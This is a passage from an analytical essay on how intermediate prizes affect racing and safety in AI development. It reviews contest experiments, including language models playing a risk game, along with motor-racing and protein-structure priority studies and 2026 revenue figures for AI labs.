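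The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. This maximum was 10 percent for one group of 98 people, 60 percent for another of 105, and 90 percent for a third of 138. Losers faced no setback and kept their round earnings, however unsafe they had been.

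From the second round on, people chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, but they were not. The higher rate at 10 percent is hard to interpret because the researchers added that group after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. After controlling for nationality and other characteristics, the researchers found no clear effect of the maximum risk.

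The rules of the game may explain why risk mattered so little. Here is what a player can expect to earn in a nine-round race against a rival that is always safe:

| Maximum risk | Never unsafe | Unsafe once | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

A single unsafe step wins the whole prize and carries only a ninth of the maximum risk, so it is worth taking even when that maximum is 90 percent. But the rival can see the step and take one of its own in the next round.

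Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one. Fernández Domingos and Han estimate that a player who would be unsafe half the time after a rival's safe move would be unsafe about 70 percent of the time after an unsafe one. A separate test of how willing players were to gamble did not predict their choices.

The evidence that falling behind makes people unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from a regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, and the effect depends on what both players did in the previous round. For a player who would be unsafe half the time when level with the rival, the estimated unsafe rate after both have been safe is 57 percent when one step behind and 43 percent when one step ahead. If the player has just been unsafe and the rival safe, the pattern reverses, to 46 percent when behind and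 54 percent when ahead. Even the first effect is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first move.

It is also hard to tell how being ahead affects players' safety choices, because players get ahead by taking unsafe steps. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reports that winners in the same data were unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

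### The missing second prize

All three groups had the same first prize and no second prize, so the experiment does not show whether an intermediate prize makes people choose more safely. The payoffs suggest that it could weaken the temptation to be unsafe but still leave it strong. If the loser received 30 points and tied players shared both prizes, then with a maximum risk of 60 percent, the gain from taking one unsafe step against a safe rival would fall from 44 to 29 points.

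The second prize would not discourage a player who was sure to lose from making unsafe choices. Such a player earns 1.4 extra points from each unsafe choice and risks nothing, because setbacks happen only to winners. Players who had fallen behind may therefore have made some of their unsafe choices to collect these points rather than to catch up.

The second prize would have more influence if the rules were changed slightly so that losers could also suffer setbacks. Each unsafe choice in a nine-round race would then add 6.7 percentage points of risk. With a second prize of 30, the loser would lose an average of 2 points from the prize alone, more than the 1.4 points it gains. The second prize would then work like the guaranteed stakes discussed earlier. An experiment that varied both the second prize and the loser's exposure to setbacks would test the central question about intermediate prizes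 fairly directly, with only small changes to the existing software.

### Language models in the same game

In August 2026 Pham and colleagues had language models play this game against copies of themselves. These are the unsafe rates over the first five rounds, for six of the seven models they compared with people:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
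| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The average rate of unsafe choices can hide very different behavior. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and in almost none when it was 90 percent, so it responded to risk far more than people did. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but the rival's last move, which best predicted people's choices, was a poor predictor of the model's.

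Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five companies, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead, 30 percent in the middle and 33 percent in last place. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rates were 84, 85 and 87 percent. Neither model became steadily more or less safe as the number of companies rose.

These results are weak evidence about AI companies, partly because they depend so much on wording. When the instructions described the company's executive as keen to take risks instead of averse to them, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, far more than any effect of rank. With the bolder descriptions, GPT-5-nano also played unsafe more often in first place than in last.

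It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. More capable models might do much better. As in the experiment with people, no race had a second prize.

### Splitting a prize in the laboratory

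Sheremeta (2009), in *Essays on Experimental Investigation of Lottery Contests*, tested the raffle contest directly. In the main version, students received 60 tokens in each round and chose how many to spend on a chance of winning. The experiment involved 132 students and divided the same total prize of 120 in four ways:

| Contest | Predicted spending per person |
|---|---|
| Four people, one prize of 120 | 22.5 |
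| Four people, prizes of 90 and 30 | 20 |
| Four people, two prizes of 60 | 17.5 |
| Two separate pairs, one prize of 60 each | 15 |

In the comparisons Sheremeta set out to test, the students' behavior matched the order predicted by Clark and Riis's rule. The single prize drew the most spending, equal prizes drew less than unequal ones, and four people competing for two prizes spent more than two separate pairs. This supports the claim that a split prize slows contestants down.

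Sheremeta never added a second prize to an unchanged first prize, so the experiment did not test the more worrying prediction that adding one can make contestants speed up when there are three or more.

The students also spent more than predicted in every version, partly, it seems, because they had money to spend. In one session, 12 students received 40 tokens per round instead of 60. Somebody who wants only to maximize earnings would spend 22.5 on the single prize in either case, but Sheremeta reports in *Contest Design*, the journal version of the study, that the overspending disappeared when people had less to spend. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier worry about interim income, since some of the students behaved a little like the team that spends whatever it has.

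*Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) compared a raffle for a whole prize with a contest that divides the prize in proportion to performance. A contestant who performs twice as well as their only rival has a two-thirds chance of winning the raffle, or gets two thirds of the divided prize for certain. The predicted effort is the same in both, but people tried harder in the raffle. They tried hardest when the best performer won the whole prize, as the theory predicts.

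Contest models of AI use one formula for both a lab's chance of winning and its share of a market. If labs respond as the participants in this experiment did, a market that divides customers among several labs will produce less racing than the formula predicts. Sharing the prize also made participants' effort depend less on how much they enjoyed winning.

### A prize halfway through

*Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests* (Klein and Schmutzler, 2021) describes an experiment closer to a race that continues after somebody has won a prize. Klein and Schmutzler paired 96 students in Zurich for two-stage contests. Each student chose an effort level in each stage, a random number represented luck, and doubling effort quadrupled its cost. In one version, the student with the better total over both stages won 300 points. In another, the leader after the first stage won 150 points, and the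 student with the better total at the end won the other 150.

The halfway prize comes out of the final prize, so theory predicts that people will hurry to win it and then slow down:

| Average effort | Final prize only, predicted | Final prize only, observed | With halfway prize, predicted | With halfway prize, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 32.1 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 36.5 |
| Second stage | 32.1 | 32.6 | 16.0 | 26.7 |
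| Both stages | 32.1 | 34.5 | 27.4 | 31.6 |

With a halfway prize, people's effort in the second stage was 18 percent lower than with a single final prize, a much smaller drop than the predicted 50 percent. The predicted rise in first-stage effort did not happen, because people were already trying hard for the final prize. Over the whole contest, the halfway prize reduced effort by 8 percent, about half the predicted amount.

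A third version consisted of two unconnected contests for 150 each. Theory predicts that a single final prize will produce 41 percent more effort than this version, but in the experiment the increase was only about 10 percent. Klein and Schmutzler trace much of this shortfall to people who had lost the first stage. When the second stage was a fresh contest, they tried harder than winners who had made the same effort in the first stage. When only the final total counted, they tried less hard on average.

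Individual responses varied widely around that average. With a single final prize, 24 percent of those who were behind made no effort in the second stage, and 23 percent made the maximum effort. Most of those who gave up were far behind, while most of those who tried hardest were close behind. A prize that gives lagging labs a fresh start could therefore keep some of them from giving up. New generations of AI models may already have this effect if, as Arbel and Tokson argue, leads do not last.

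### Strong and weak contestants

AI labs differ a great deal in ability, unlike the students in Sheremeta's experiment, who were about equally able to buy raffle tickets. *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations* (Müller and Schotter, 2010) tested the theory of how to divide prizes among people of different abilities, which predicts that effort rises smoothly with ability. Total behavior was consistent with the theory, but individuals split into two groups. Those with low ability made little or no effort, while those with high ability tried too hard.

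If labs behave this way, a second prize may speed up the weakest labs less than theory suggests, because many of them will have dropped out. The leader may race harder than its prize spread can explain. A government that knew only the industry's total spending could miss both effects.

Freeman and Gelber (2010) compared a single prize with several in a different task, solving mazes. *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) reports that participants in that experiment solved more mazes in total when there were several prizes. This agrees with the theory that splitting a prize can raise effort when abilities differ and costs are convex, and it shows that Sheremeta's result for the raffle does not hold for every contest.

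Contestants can also gain rank by damaging others' work. Cason and colleagues cite Harbring and Irlenbusch, among others, to support the concern that winner-take-all prizes may encourage sabotage. A smaller gap between prizes would reduce the reward for both sabotage and speed, although sabotage is a different problem from corner-cutting.

### Who enters

Cason and colleagues tested whether shared prizes attract more contestants. The task was to add up sets of five two-digit numbers for five minutes. In each round, 69 students could either take 40 cents per correct answer or enter a four-person contest for 20 dollars. In some rounds the best performer won the whole 20 dollars, and in others the contestants shared it in proportion to their correct answers. Before choosing, students saw how well their three opponents had done in an earlier test.

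| Opponents | Entered winner-take-all contest | Entered shared-prize contest |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| Stronger group | 25% | 43% |
| Group with one outstanding performer | 7% | 51% |
| All contests | 41% | 62% |

The results match the prediction that sharing the prize attracts weaker contestants without discouraging stronger ones. The effect was largest when one opponent was far better than the rest. A company that would never challenge the leading AI lab for first place might similarly enter the race for a share of the market.

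Those who entered solved about as many problems under either rule, so the extra entrants raised the contest's total output by 40 percent. In the earlier raffle example, a split prize brought in a fourth lab but made each lab work 27 percent less, so total effort fell slightly. The experiment is not strong evidence against that prediction, because people who add numbers for five minutes may work nearly as fast as they can whatever the prize, while a lab can decide to buy half as many chips.

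The increase also came largely from people who would otherwise have solved the same problems for piece-rate pay. Counting everyone's work, students solved 2,517 problems under a winner-take-all prize and 2,580 under a shared one. For AI, this suggests asking what an entrant would have done without the prize. If a company moves its engineers and chips from medical software to frontier models, the race gains resources but the economy as a whole does not.

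People also entered too often. Cason and colleagues estimate that 36 percent of entries were mistakes, because the student could have expected to earn more from piece-rate pay. Only 8.5 percent of decisions to stay out were mistakes. *Contests with entry fees* also finds that too many people enter when fees are high, and that entrants spend more than theory predicts at every fee. If companies are as optimistic as these students, a second prize could attract entrants even when it is too small to cover their expected costs.

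### From students to AI labs

Overspending in these experiments suggests that many people value winning for its own sake. A second prize doesn't change that value, so it will reduce effort by a smaller proportion than if people cared only about the money. In the two-lab raffle, adding a second prize of 40 to a first prize of 100 cuts each lab's effort from 25 to 15, a 40 percent drop. If winning itself is worth another 100 to each lab, effort falls from 50 to 40, a drop of only 20 percent.

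The pleasure of winning may matter less when billions of dollars are at stake than when the prize is £2. But the people who run AI labs may have much stronger reasons to want to be first than a student playing a game for enjoyment. Some want a place in history, and some believe the world will be safer if they win. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a smaller prize spread reduces effort than of how much it reduces it.

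The experiments provide even less evidence about safety. In the AI-race experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and nobody could lose more than they had earned in the game. A lab's accident can harm its rivals and the public. Its employees may therefore refuse risks that an anonymous player would accept for a few pence, or they may take more risks because other people would bear most of the harm. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger.

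Klein and Schmutzler's students played 30 rounds, and those competing for two separate prizes reduced their effort considerably in later rounds, so their behavior moved closer to the theory as they gained experience. An AI lab that expects only one decisive race will not have that practice, so its response to a new prize may be more like the students' early rounds, when how the prize money was divided made less difference.

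## Evidence from motor racing and scientific priority races

Racing drivers and scientists compete for rank throughout their careers, unlike students who play an unfamiliar game for an hour. Researchers can also observe speed and care separately in both fields, because race officials record accidents as well as finishing places, and a public database records the accuracy of each new protein structure.

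### Prize money and accidents

Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, studied 44 drivers in 28 races from the 1990 season of NASCAR, an American stock-car series. For each race they calculated how much more the top 20 finishers won, on average, than the drivers behind them. This gap averaged about $11,400. Below that level, widening the gap by $1,000 improved drivers' results by almost five places, on a score that combines finishing place with the speed of the race. Above that level, widening it further made almost no difference.

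The score is an awkward measure because one driver can gain a place only if another loses it. Any overall improvement must therefore come mostly from faster races, and speed also depends on the track. A second set of races avoids part of this problem because teams drove as far as they could in a fixed time. In those races, an extra $1,000 for the top five was associated with an increase of about 1.9 miles per hour in average speed, though the courses also differed.

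Becker and Huselid measured recklessness by counting caution laps, which everyone drives slowly while crews clear debris from the track. The NASCAR races averaged about 40 caution laps. The prize gap had no clear effect on this number overall. But when they split the races at a gap of about $14,200, each extra $1,000 was associated with 5.5 fewer caution laps below that level and 4.5 more above it.

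The increase at the top depends on very few races, since only three had gaps above $13,000. It also shrinks considerably if the analysis includes the Daytona race, which Becker and Huselid left out because its prizes were so large. The study is therefore weak evidence that very large prizes make drivers reckless, and no evidence that smaller gaps always make them more careful.

Becker and Huselid's study also does not directly test the effect of a second prize. Its measure of the prize gap compares the top half of the field with the rest, so adding money to the tenth-place prize widens the gap as much as adding the same amount to the first. When they looked separately at the top ten places and the next ten, widening either gap by 1,000 dollars improved results by a similar amount, although the estimate for the lower places was too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero. This fits the prediction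 that prizes in the middle of a large field make contestants try harder.

A driver who crashes may lose the race, but the others still collect their prizes and may finish higher. Because drivers share no stake that one accident could destroy, these results do not test the strongest argument for intermediate prizes in AI. NASCAR officials can also order a reckless driver off the track during the race, and AI labs have no comparable referee.

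### Crashes in the middle of the ranking

*Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) modelled the chance that a NASCAR driver would crash, using races from 1990 to 2003. Drivers crashed more often when rivals just below them in the ranking threatened to overtake them. Rivals just above them had a smaller effect.

A driver in twelfth place can face this pressure as easily as the leader, so a rank prize may create danger around any place worth defending. In the earlier example of three labs on course to score 10, 8 and 6, with prizes of 100 and 30, the middle lab took a shortcut only if its chance of success exceeded 30 percent. If the third lab catches up to 8, the middle lab has only an even chance of winning the 30 by being cautious, which is worth 15 on average. It would then take any shortcut with more than a 15 percent chance of success.

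Close rivalry also seems to be a problem near the top of the rankings. Greve, who writes about research on organizations, describes a study of Formula One in which drivers of similar age collided especially often if they also had similar status. The same was true when the drivers ranked high and the season was nearly over.

A rival trying to move up may have caused a driver's crash, so a crash does not prove that the driver took a risk. Both racing studies concern how close the rivals were, so they can't show how many crashes a larger prize for a middle place would cause. *Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament* found that the pressure from below was strongest when the ranking changed little from race to race, which focused drivers' attention on their nearest rivals. If leads in AI are as short-lived as Arbel and Tokson argue, labs may feel less of this pressure.

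### What second place is worth in science

Scientists who finish second often fear that they will get no credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much credit they get in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before publishing a structure, a team deposits it in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until publication. Hill and Stein found 1,611 cases between 1999 and 2017 in which one team published when another had already deposited the same or a very similar protein. The second team had finished the work independently but was "scooped", meaning that its structure came out later.

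Scooped papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning papers over five years, or about 44 percent of each pair's total. They were also 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, which explains most of the difference in citations. Winning teams came from top universities somewhat more often, but adjusting for differences between the teams changed the results only slightly.

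The size of the second prize depended on how late the runner-up published. Papers that came out within about a month of the winner's had no fewer citations, while those about eight months behind had roughly half as many. Weaker projects may have taken longer to publish, so the delay itself may not explain the whole difference. But a second prize that shrinks with time still rewards speed, much like a threshold prize with a closing date. An AI company whose model sells well only if it appears within weeks of the leader's would face a similar incentive.

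Reputation mattered too. When a prominent team competed with a little-known one, the prominent team received 65 percent of their combined citations if it won and 54 percent if it lost. The little-known team received 46 percent if it won and 35 percent if it lost. Both gained 11 percentage points by winning, but the prominent team had much more credit that didn't depend on the result. Similarly, a well-known AI company with loyal customers may keep more of its business after losing than a start-up would.

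Some scientists learned before finishing that they had lost the race. Those who carried on took about 1.4 years longer than teams that had already deposited their work. They tended to add more structures or study what the protein did, and some used the winner's structure to help solve their own. An AI lab that has lost a race might also slow down and specialize. However, the data include only teams that persisted, and a scientist who comes second doesn't usually enter another race for the same protein.

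### A second prize that researchers underestimate

Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to imagine being scooped. On average, they expected the scooped paper to receive 29 percent of the two papers' combined citations, when the actual share was 44 percent. They estimated a 27 percent chance of being scooped between submission and publication, compared with about 8 percent in the data. Only 9 percent of those contacted replied, and some may have been thinking of competing papers that the data would not count. Even so, the error about citations is large enough to affect how hard scientists race.

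A model in Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) can show by how much. A scientist decides how many months, $m$, to spend on a project. More time improves its quality, $Q$, but gives a rival more chance to publish first. The scientist doesn't know whether there is a rival or when that rival began. The best time to stop is when

$$\frac{Q'(m)}{Q(m)} = r + \frac{g}{2\Delta}\times\frac{\theta_1-\theta_2}{(1-g/2)\,\theta_1+(g/2)\,\theta_2}$$

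The left side is the proportional improvement in quality from one more month. On the right, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, and the other term is the share of expected credit that the scientist loses by taking a month longer. A rival is in the race with probability $g$ and is equally likely to have started at any time up to $\Delta$ months before or after the scientist. First place earns credit $\theta_1$ and second place earns $\theta_2$.

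Suppose a rival is certain, $\Delta$ is six months, the discount rate is 2 percent a month, and each month of work closes about 8 percent of the remaining gap to a perfect result. The division of credit then has a large effect:

| Credit for first and second place | Credit lost per month of delay | Months of work | Quality, compared with a perfect result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 (winner-take-all) | 16.7% | 4.4 | 31% |
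| 71 and 29 (what scientists expect) | 7% | 7.9 | 48% |
| 56 and 44 (what they get) | 2% | 13.5 | 68% |
| No rival | 0% | 19.7 | 81% |

The figures for months and quality depend on these assumptions, but the problem is more general. Scientists decide how long to work based on the split of credit they expect (71 and 29, the middle row), even if they later come second and receive 44 percent. If journals gave runners-up more credit but scientists didn't notice, the scientists would hurry just as much as before. The same applies to an AI lab that doubts a government will buy the second-best system.

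In the model, a second prize can also backfire by attracting rivals. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth nothing, and there is a 30 percent chance of a rival. A month's delay reduces expected credit by 2.9 percent. Adding a second prize of 50 lowers that loss to 1.4 percent. But if the prize also doubles the chance of a rival to 60 percent, the loss returns to 2.9 percent and the scientist hurries as much as before.

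### Competition and the quality of research

*Race to the Bottom* also tests whether competition lowers quality in practice. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only facts that scientists knew before they began working on it. They then compared promising structures, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th.

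The promising structures were about 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished them about two and a half months faster, but the results were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The quality measure combines three technical checks of how precise a structure is and how well it fits the evidence. Unlike a citation count, it doesn't give a careless paper a higher score for being on a popular subject.

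Protein size and complexity, which might make promising proteins harder to solve, accounted for only about a tenth of the difference in quality. The same scientist also tended to do poorer work on more promising proteins, so the result isn't due only to careless people choosing popular projects.

The best comparison is with publicly funded groups whose mission was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They published only about a fifth of their structures and had less reason to care about coming first. These groups spent longer on promising proteins than on less promising ones, while other scientists spent less time. Both produced lower-quality structures for promising proteins, but the drop was smaller in the public groups. Using the public groups as a baseline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortened work on promising structures by over four months and lowered their quality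 by 0.4 standard deviations.

This supports the idea that a developer with less interest in winning would be more careful, which is one argument for a public AI project. It is less clear that a second prize for private labs would have the same effect, because the public groups differed in mission and funding as well as in the reward for coming first, and the study did not vary the runner-up's share.

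In an experiment, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists how they would finish a project. The planned time was 11 months among those told that a rival was very likely and 17 months among those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group scored only 3.4 percent lower on planned checks, though its members were 5 to 10 percent less likely to plan repeat or additional experiments. Researchers in other fields gave broadly similar answers. Scientists may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, but they may also have expected to save much of the time by working harder.

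Like structural biologists, AI labs keep much of their progress secret and can work faster by taking less care. But a poor protein structure leaves rivals' work and rewards intact and can be replaced, whereas there might be no opportunity to repair the damage after an AI catastrophe. Later teams made up about three quarters of the quality lost on promising protein structures. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and Hill and Stein estimate that repeating the work has cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971.

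### Protecting scientists who come second

Some journals have tried to make second place more valuable. In 2018 *PLoS Biology* formally agreed to consider papers that confirm or extend a recently published study. Its editors compared being scooped to summiting Everest second, which they called "still an incredible achievement". Other journals offer a grace period after a rival publishes.

These policies should help most when a team has not yet submitted its paper. In *Scooped!*, about 90 percent of the scooped papers that appeared in leading journals such as *Science* and *Nature* were already under review when the rival's work came out. If journals guaranteed to consider later papers, a team could spend another month on checks without losing its chance at a good journal. A short grace period would help less, because the team would still have to rush to meet the deadline.

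Hill and Stein do not test whether such policies made scientists more careful. The races they study end in 2017, before *PLoS Biology* adopted its policy. A fair test would have to compare the quality of work at similar journals before and after the change, and check whether more teams entered the same races.

Scientists are also unlikely to slow down for a second prize that journals prefer to keep quiet. One publisher offered Hill and Stein its editorial dates only on condition of anonymity, because it worried about public evidence that it accepted scooped papers. A government that wanted AI labs to slow down would need to announce the prize's terms early and commit the money, so that labs could count on it when deciding how much testing to do.

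## What near-frontier developers earn in 2026

Customers and investors already pay AI companies a second prize, so the companies don't have to wait for a government to announce one. The clearest example is the competition between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a year) was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion a month earlier.

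Anthropic and OpenAI count their sales differently (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's revenue would be about $70 billion.

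*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the valuation at which Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives OpenAI's valuation and commitments.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, company's own method | $81 billion | $50 billion |
| Annualized revenue, Anthropic's method | $81 billion | about $70 billion |
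| Valuation, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | $901 billion | more than $665 billion |

The runner-up in revenue therefore earns 62 or 86 percent as much as the leader, depending on the accounting. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model was roughly level with the leader's in capability.

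Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in revenue is recent. Anthropic took in $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026. OpenAI's annualized revenue was above $20 billion at the end of 2025 and passed $40 billion in August 2026, but Anthropic had already announced $47 billion in May, according to 鲍 (2026), in *冲刺IPO，OpenAI年化收入已达400亿美元*.

OpenAI kept growing even as Anthropic overtook it. Greg Brockman, its president, said that growth slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after the company launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Annualized revenue still doubled between December and August. Brockman said OpenAI grew more than 20 percent from June to July, which would account for about a third of that increase, so it probably grew by half or more in the slow first half. In a market expanding this fast, a lab can fall behind a rival and still earn far more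 than before.

The two valuations are consistent with very different values for second place. Suppose the winner will be worth $2.75 trillion and the loser nothing, and investors give Anthropic a 55 percent chance of winning. Anthropic is then worth about $1.5 trillion and OpenAI about $1.25 trillion. The valuations are the same if first place is worth $1.625 trillion, second place is worth $1.125 trillion, and Anthropic has a 75 percent chance of coming first. The prize spread is $2.75 trillion in the first case and $0.5 trillion in the second.

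### Developers further behind

A developer's earnings are harder to determine when its models are several months old. Oreskovic points out that Anthropic is the first company to go public that makes only frontier models. Google and Meta have huge businesses in search and social media, and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, also launches rockets, so their total profits are a poor measure of what a lagging model earns.

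Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide a better measure of the lag. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best one, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models on December 3, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October.

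The developer of an open-weight model may earn little from it, even if the model is very good. Customers can run the model on their own chips or pay a cloud company to run it, without paying the developer anything. Open-weight models therefore matter more because they limit what other developers can charge than as an example of a well-paid second place.

### What a laggard can charge

Suppose 100 customers would each pay the cost of running a model, plus 10 for every month it is ahead of the best free one. The free model is three months behind the leading lab, and a second lab is one month behind the leader.

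If either lab has enough chips to serve everyone, the second lab will cut its price to cost before it gives up its customers. The leader can then charge only 10, the value of its one-month lead, and the second lab earns nothing. If chips are scarce, neither lab can take all the other's customers, so neither has much reason to cut prices. Suppose one lab can serve 60 customers and the other can serve 40:

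| | Earnings in first place | Earnings one month behind | Prize spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough chips for all 100 customers | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Enough chips for 60 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Enough chips for 40 | 1,200 | 800 | 400 |

The chip shortage gives the runner-up a large income and makes first place matter less. Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue may depend on this shortage, since Anthropic has said that demand for its computing power exceeds supply. The companies are spending heavily to end the shortage. If they succeed, second place could become much less valuable without any change in the quality of the runner-up's model.

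By August 2026, OpenAI had cut the price of some models to compete with Anthropic and open-weight developers for cost-conscious customers.

If the free model were six months behind instead of three, as in cybersecurity, the lab with chips for 60 customers would earn 3,600 in first place and 3,000 in second. If it were only one month behind, the lab would earn 600 in first place and nothing in second. The prize spread is 600 in each case, so a shorter lag doesn't change the reward for overtaking a rival. But it reduces what the lab would earn in second place, which gives the lab less reason to avoid a catastrophe.

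Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, shortens that lag. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

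Switching costs help the lab that is behind. If moving to another model costs a customer 15 in staff time and new software, a lab one month behind can keep that customer without cutting its price, because the better model is worth only 10 more. Arbel and Tokson think such costs are low and that many users already treat models as interchangeable. That may be truer of someone typing questions into a chat window than of a bank that has built its software around one model and tested it for a year.

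Governments can protect a lagging developer more completely by favoring domestic companies. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government encourage other countries to buy American AI and limit Chinese companies' access to the US market where the security risks justify it. If China favors its own developers in the same way, each country has its own first prize. Moonshot can then win China's by beating DeepSeek and Alibaba, even if it is three months behind Anthropic. This weakens the race between countries but may intensify the race within each.

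### Second suppliers in defense

In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Much like the ministry in the earlier examples, it was buying from several near-frontier developers at once. But the contracts were small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, so the full value of its contract was roughly one day's revenue.

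The Pentagon later ended its contracts with Anthropic, and officials labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

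Having three other suppliers presumably made it easier for the government to drop one. As noted earlier, a second supplier can help a government refuse an unsafe system, but here the government could use the same freedom against a supplier that wanted limits on how its system was used. Contracting with several suppliers gives the buyer more power, and whether that improves safety depends on what the buyer wants.

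Losing the defense contracts does not seem to have slowed Anthropic's growth, which is consistent with how small the contracts were. This suggests that such contracts would have to be many times larger to change how these companies race.

### The dispute over winner-take-all

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) describes one route to a winner-take-all market. The first lab to go public can raise more money, spend it on chips, data centers and talent, build better models and extend its lead. CNAS finds that a few companies already dominate both chips and frontier models, and that mergers and investments between suppliers and customers could concentrate both markets further.

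Arbel and Tokson hold the opposite view. They cite the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who has argued that models are becoming commodities, and a Google engineer who wrote in a memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting protection from competitors. They also note that labs change places on capability leaderboards every month, and that customers care about price, speed and reliability as well as intelligence. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead in June but warned that its lead "could be fleeting".

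Fundraising in 2026 has so far not supported Bloomberg's version, because investors have been willing to fund several competitors at once. Anthropic went public before OpenAI and raised about $79 billion, but OpenAI had raised $122 billion privately in March and added $11 billion in November. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and Google announced plans to raise $80 billion.

The strongest argument for winner-take-all concerns future products, which this evidence doesn't cover. Some developers expect AI to take over improving AI, known as recursive self-improvement. A small lead at the right moment might then grow until nobody could catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's investor filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is its core business plan and that it will lose to its rivals without it.

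Arbel and Tokson reply that a lead would last only if AI self-improvement were exponential. They expect diminishing returns, ultimately limited by hardware and electricity, so competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves. Revenue figures can't settle this question. A lab could earn $70 billion a year in second place and still believe that the eventual winner will take nearly everything. It would then use its income to pay for the race, and even a large income would do little to ease the pressure to win.

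CNAS considers it unclear how much of the market cheap, "good enough" models will capture, which matters a great deal for any developer a few months behind the frontier.

### Whether the money has slowed anyone

The companies do not appear to be slowing their planned spending. Anthropic has committed to spend $901 billion, well above the $518 billion mentioned earlier, although the two totals may not cover the same things. About $71 billion is due in the year after September 2026, so the money from the share sale covers a little more than one year of payments.

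However, Anthropic seems to spend less of the money it raises than its 2025 losses suggested. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. With that much cash, it is probably limited by chips rather than money, so another billion dollars might not make it any faster this year. Money could become the constraint later. Just before the shares began trading, Ortutay (2026) wrote in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that the company would probably run through its cash quickly if it could not raise more soon. The share sale has postponed that problem.

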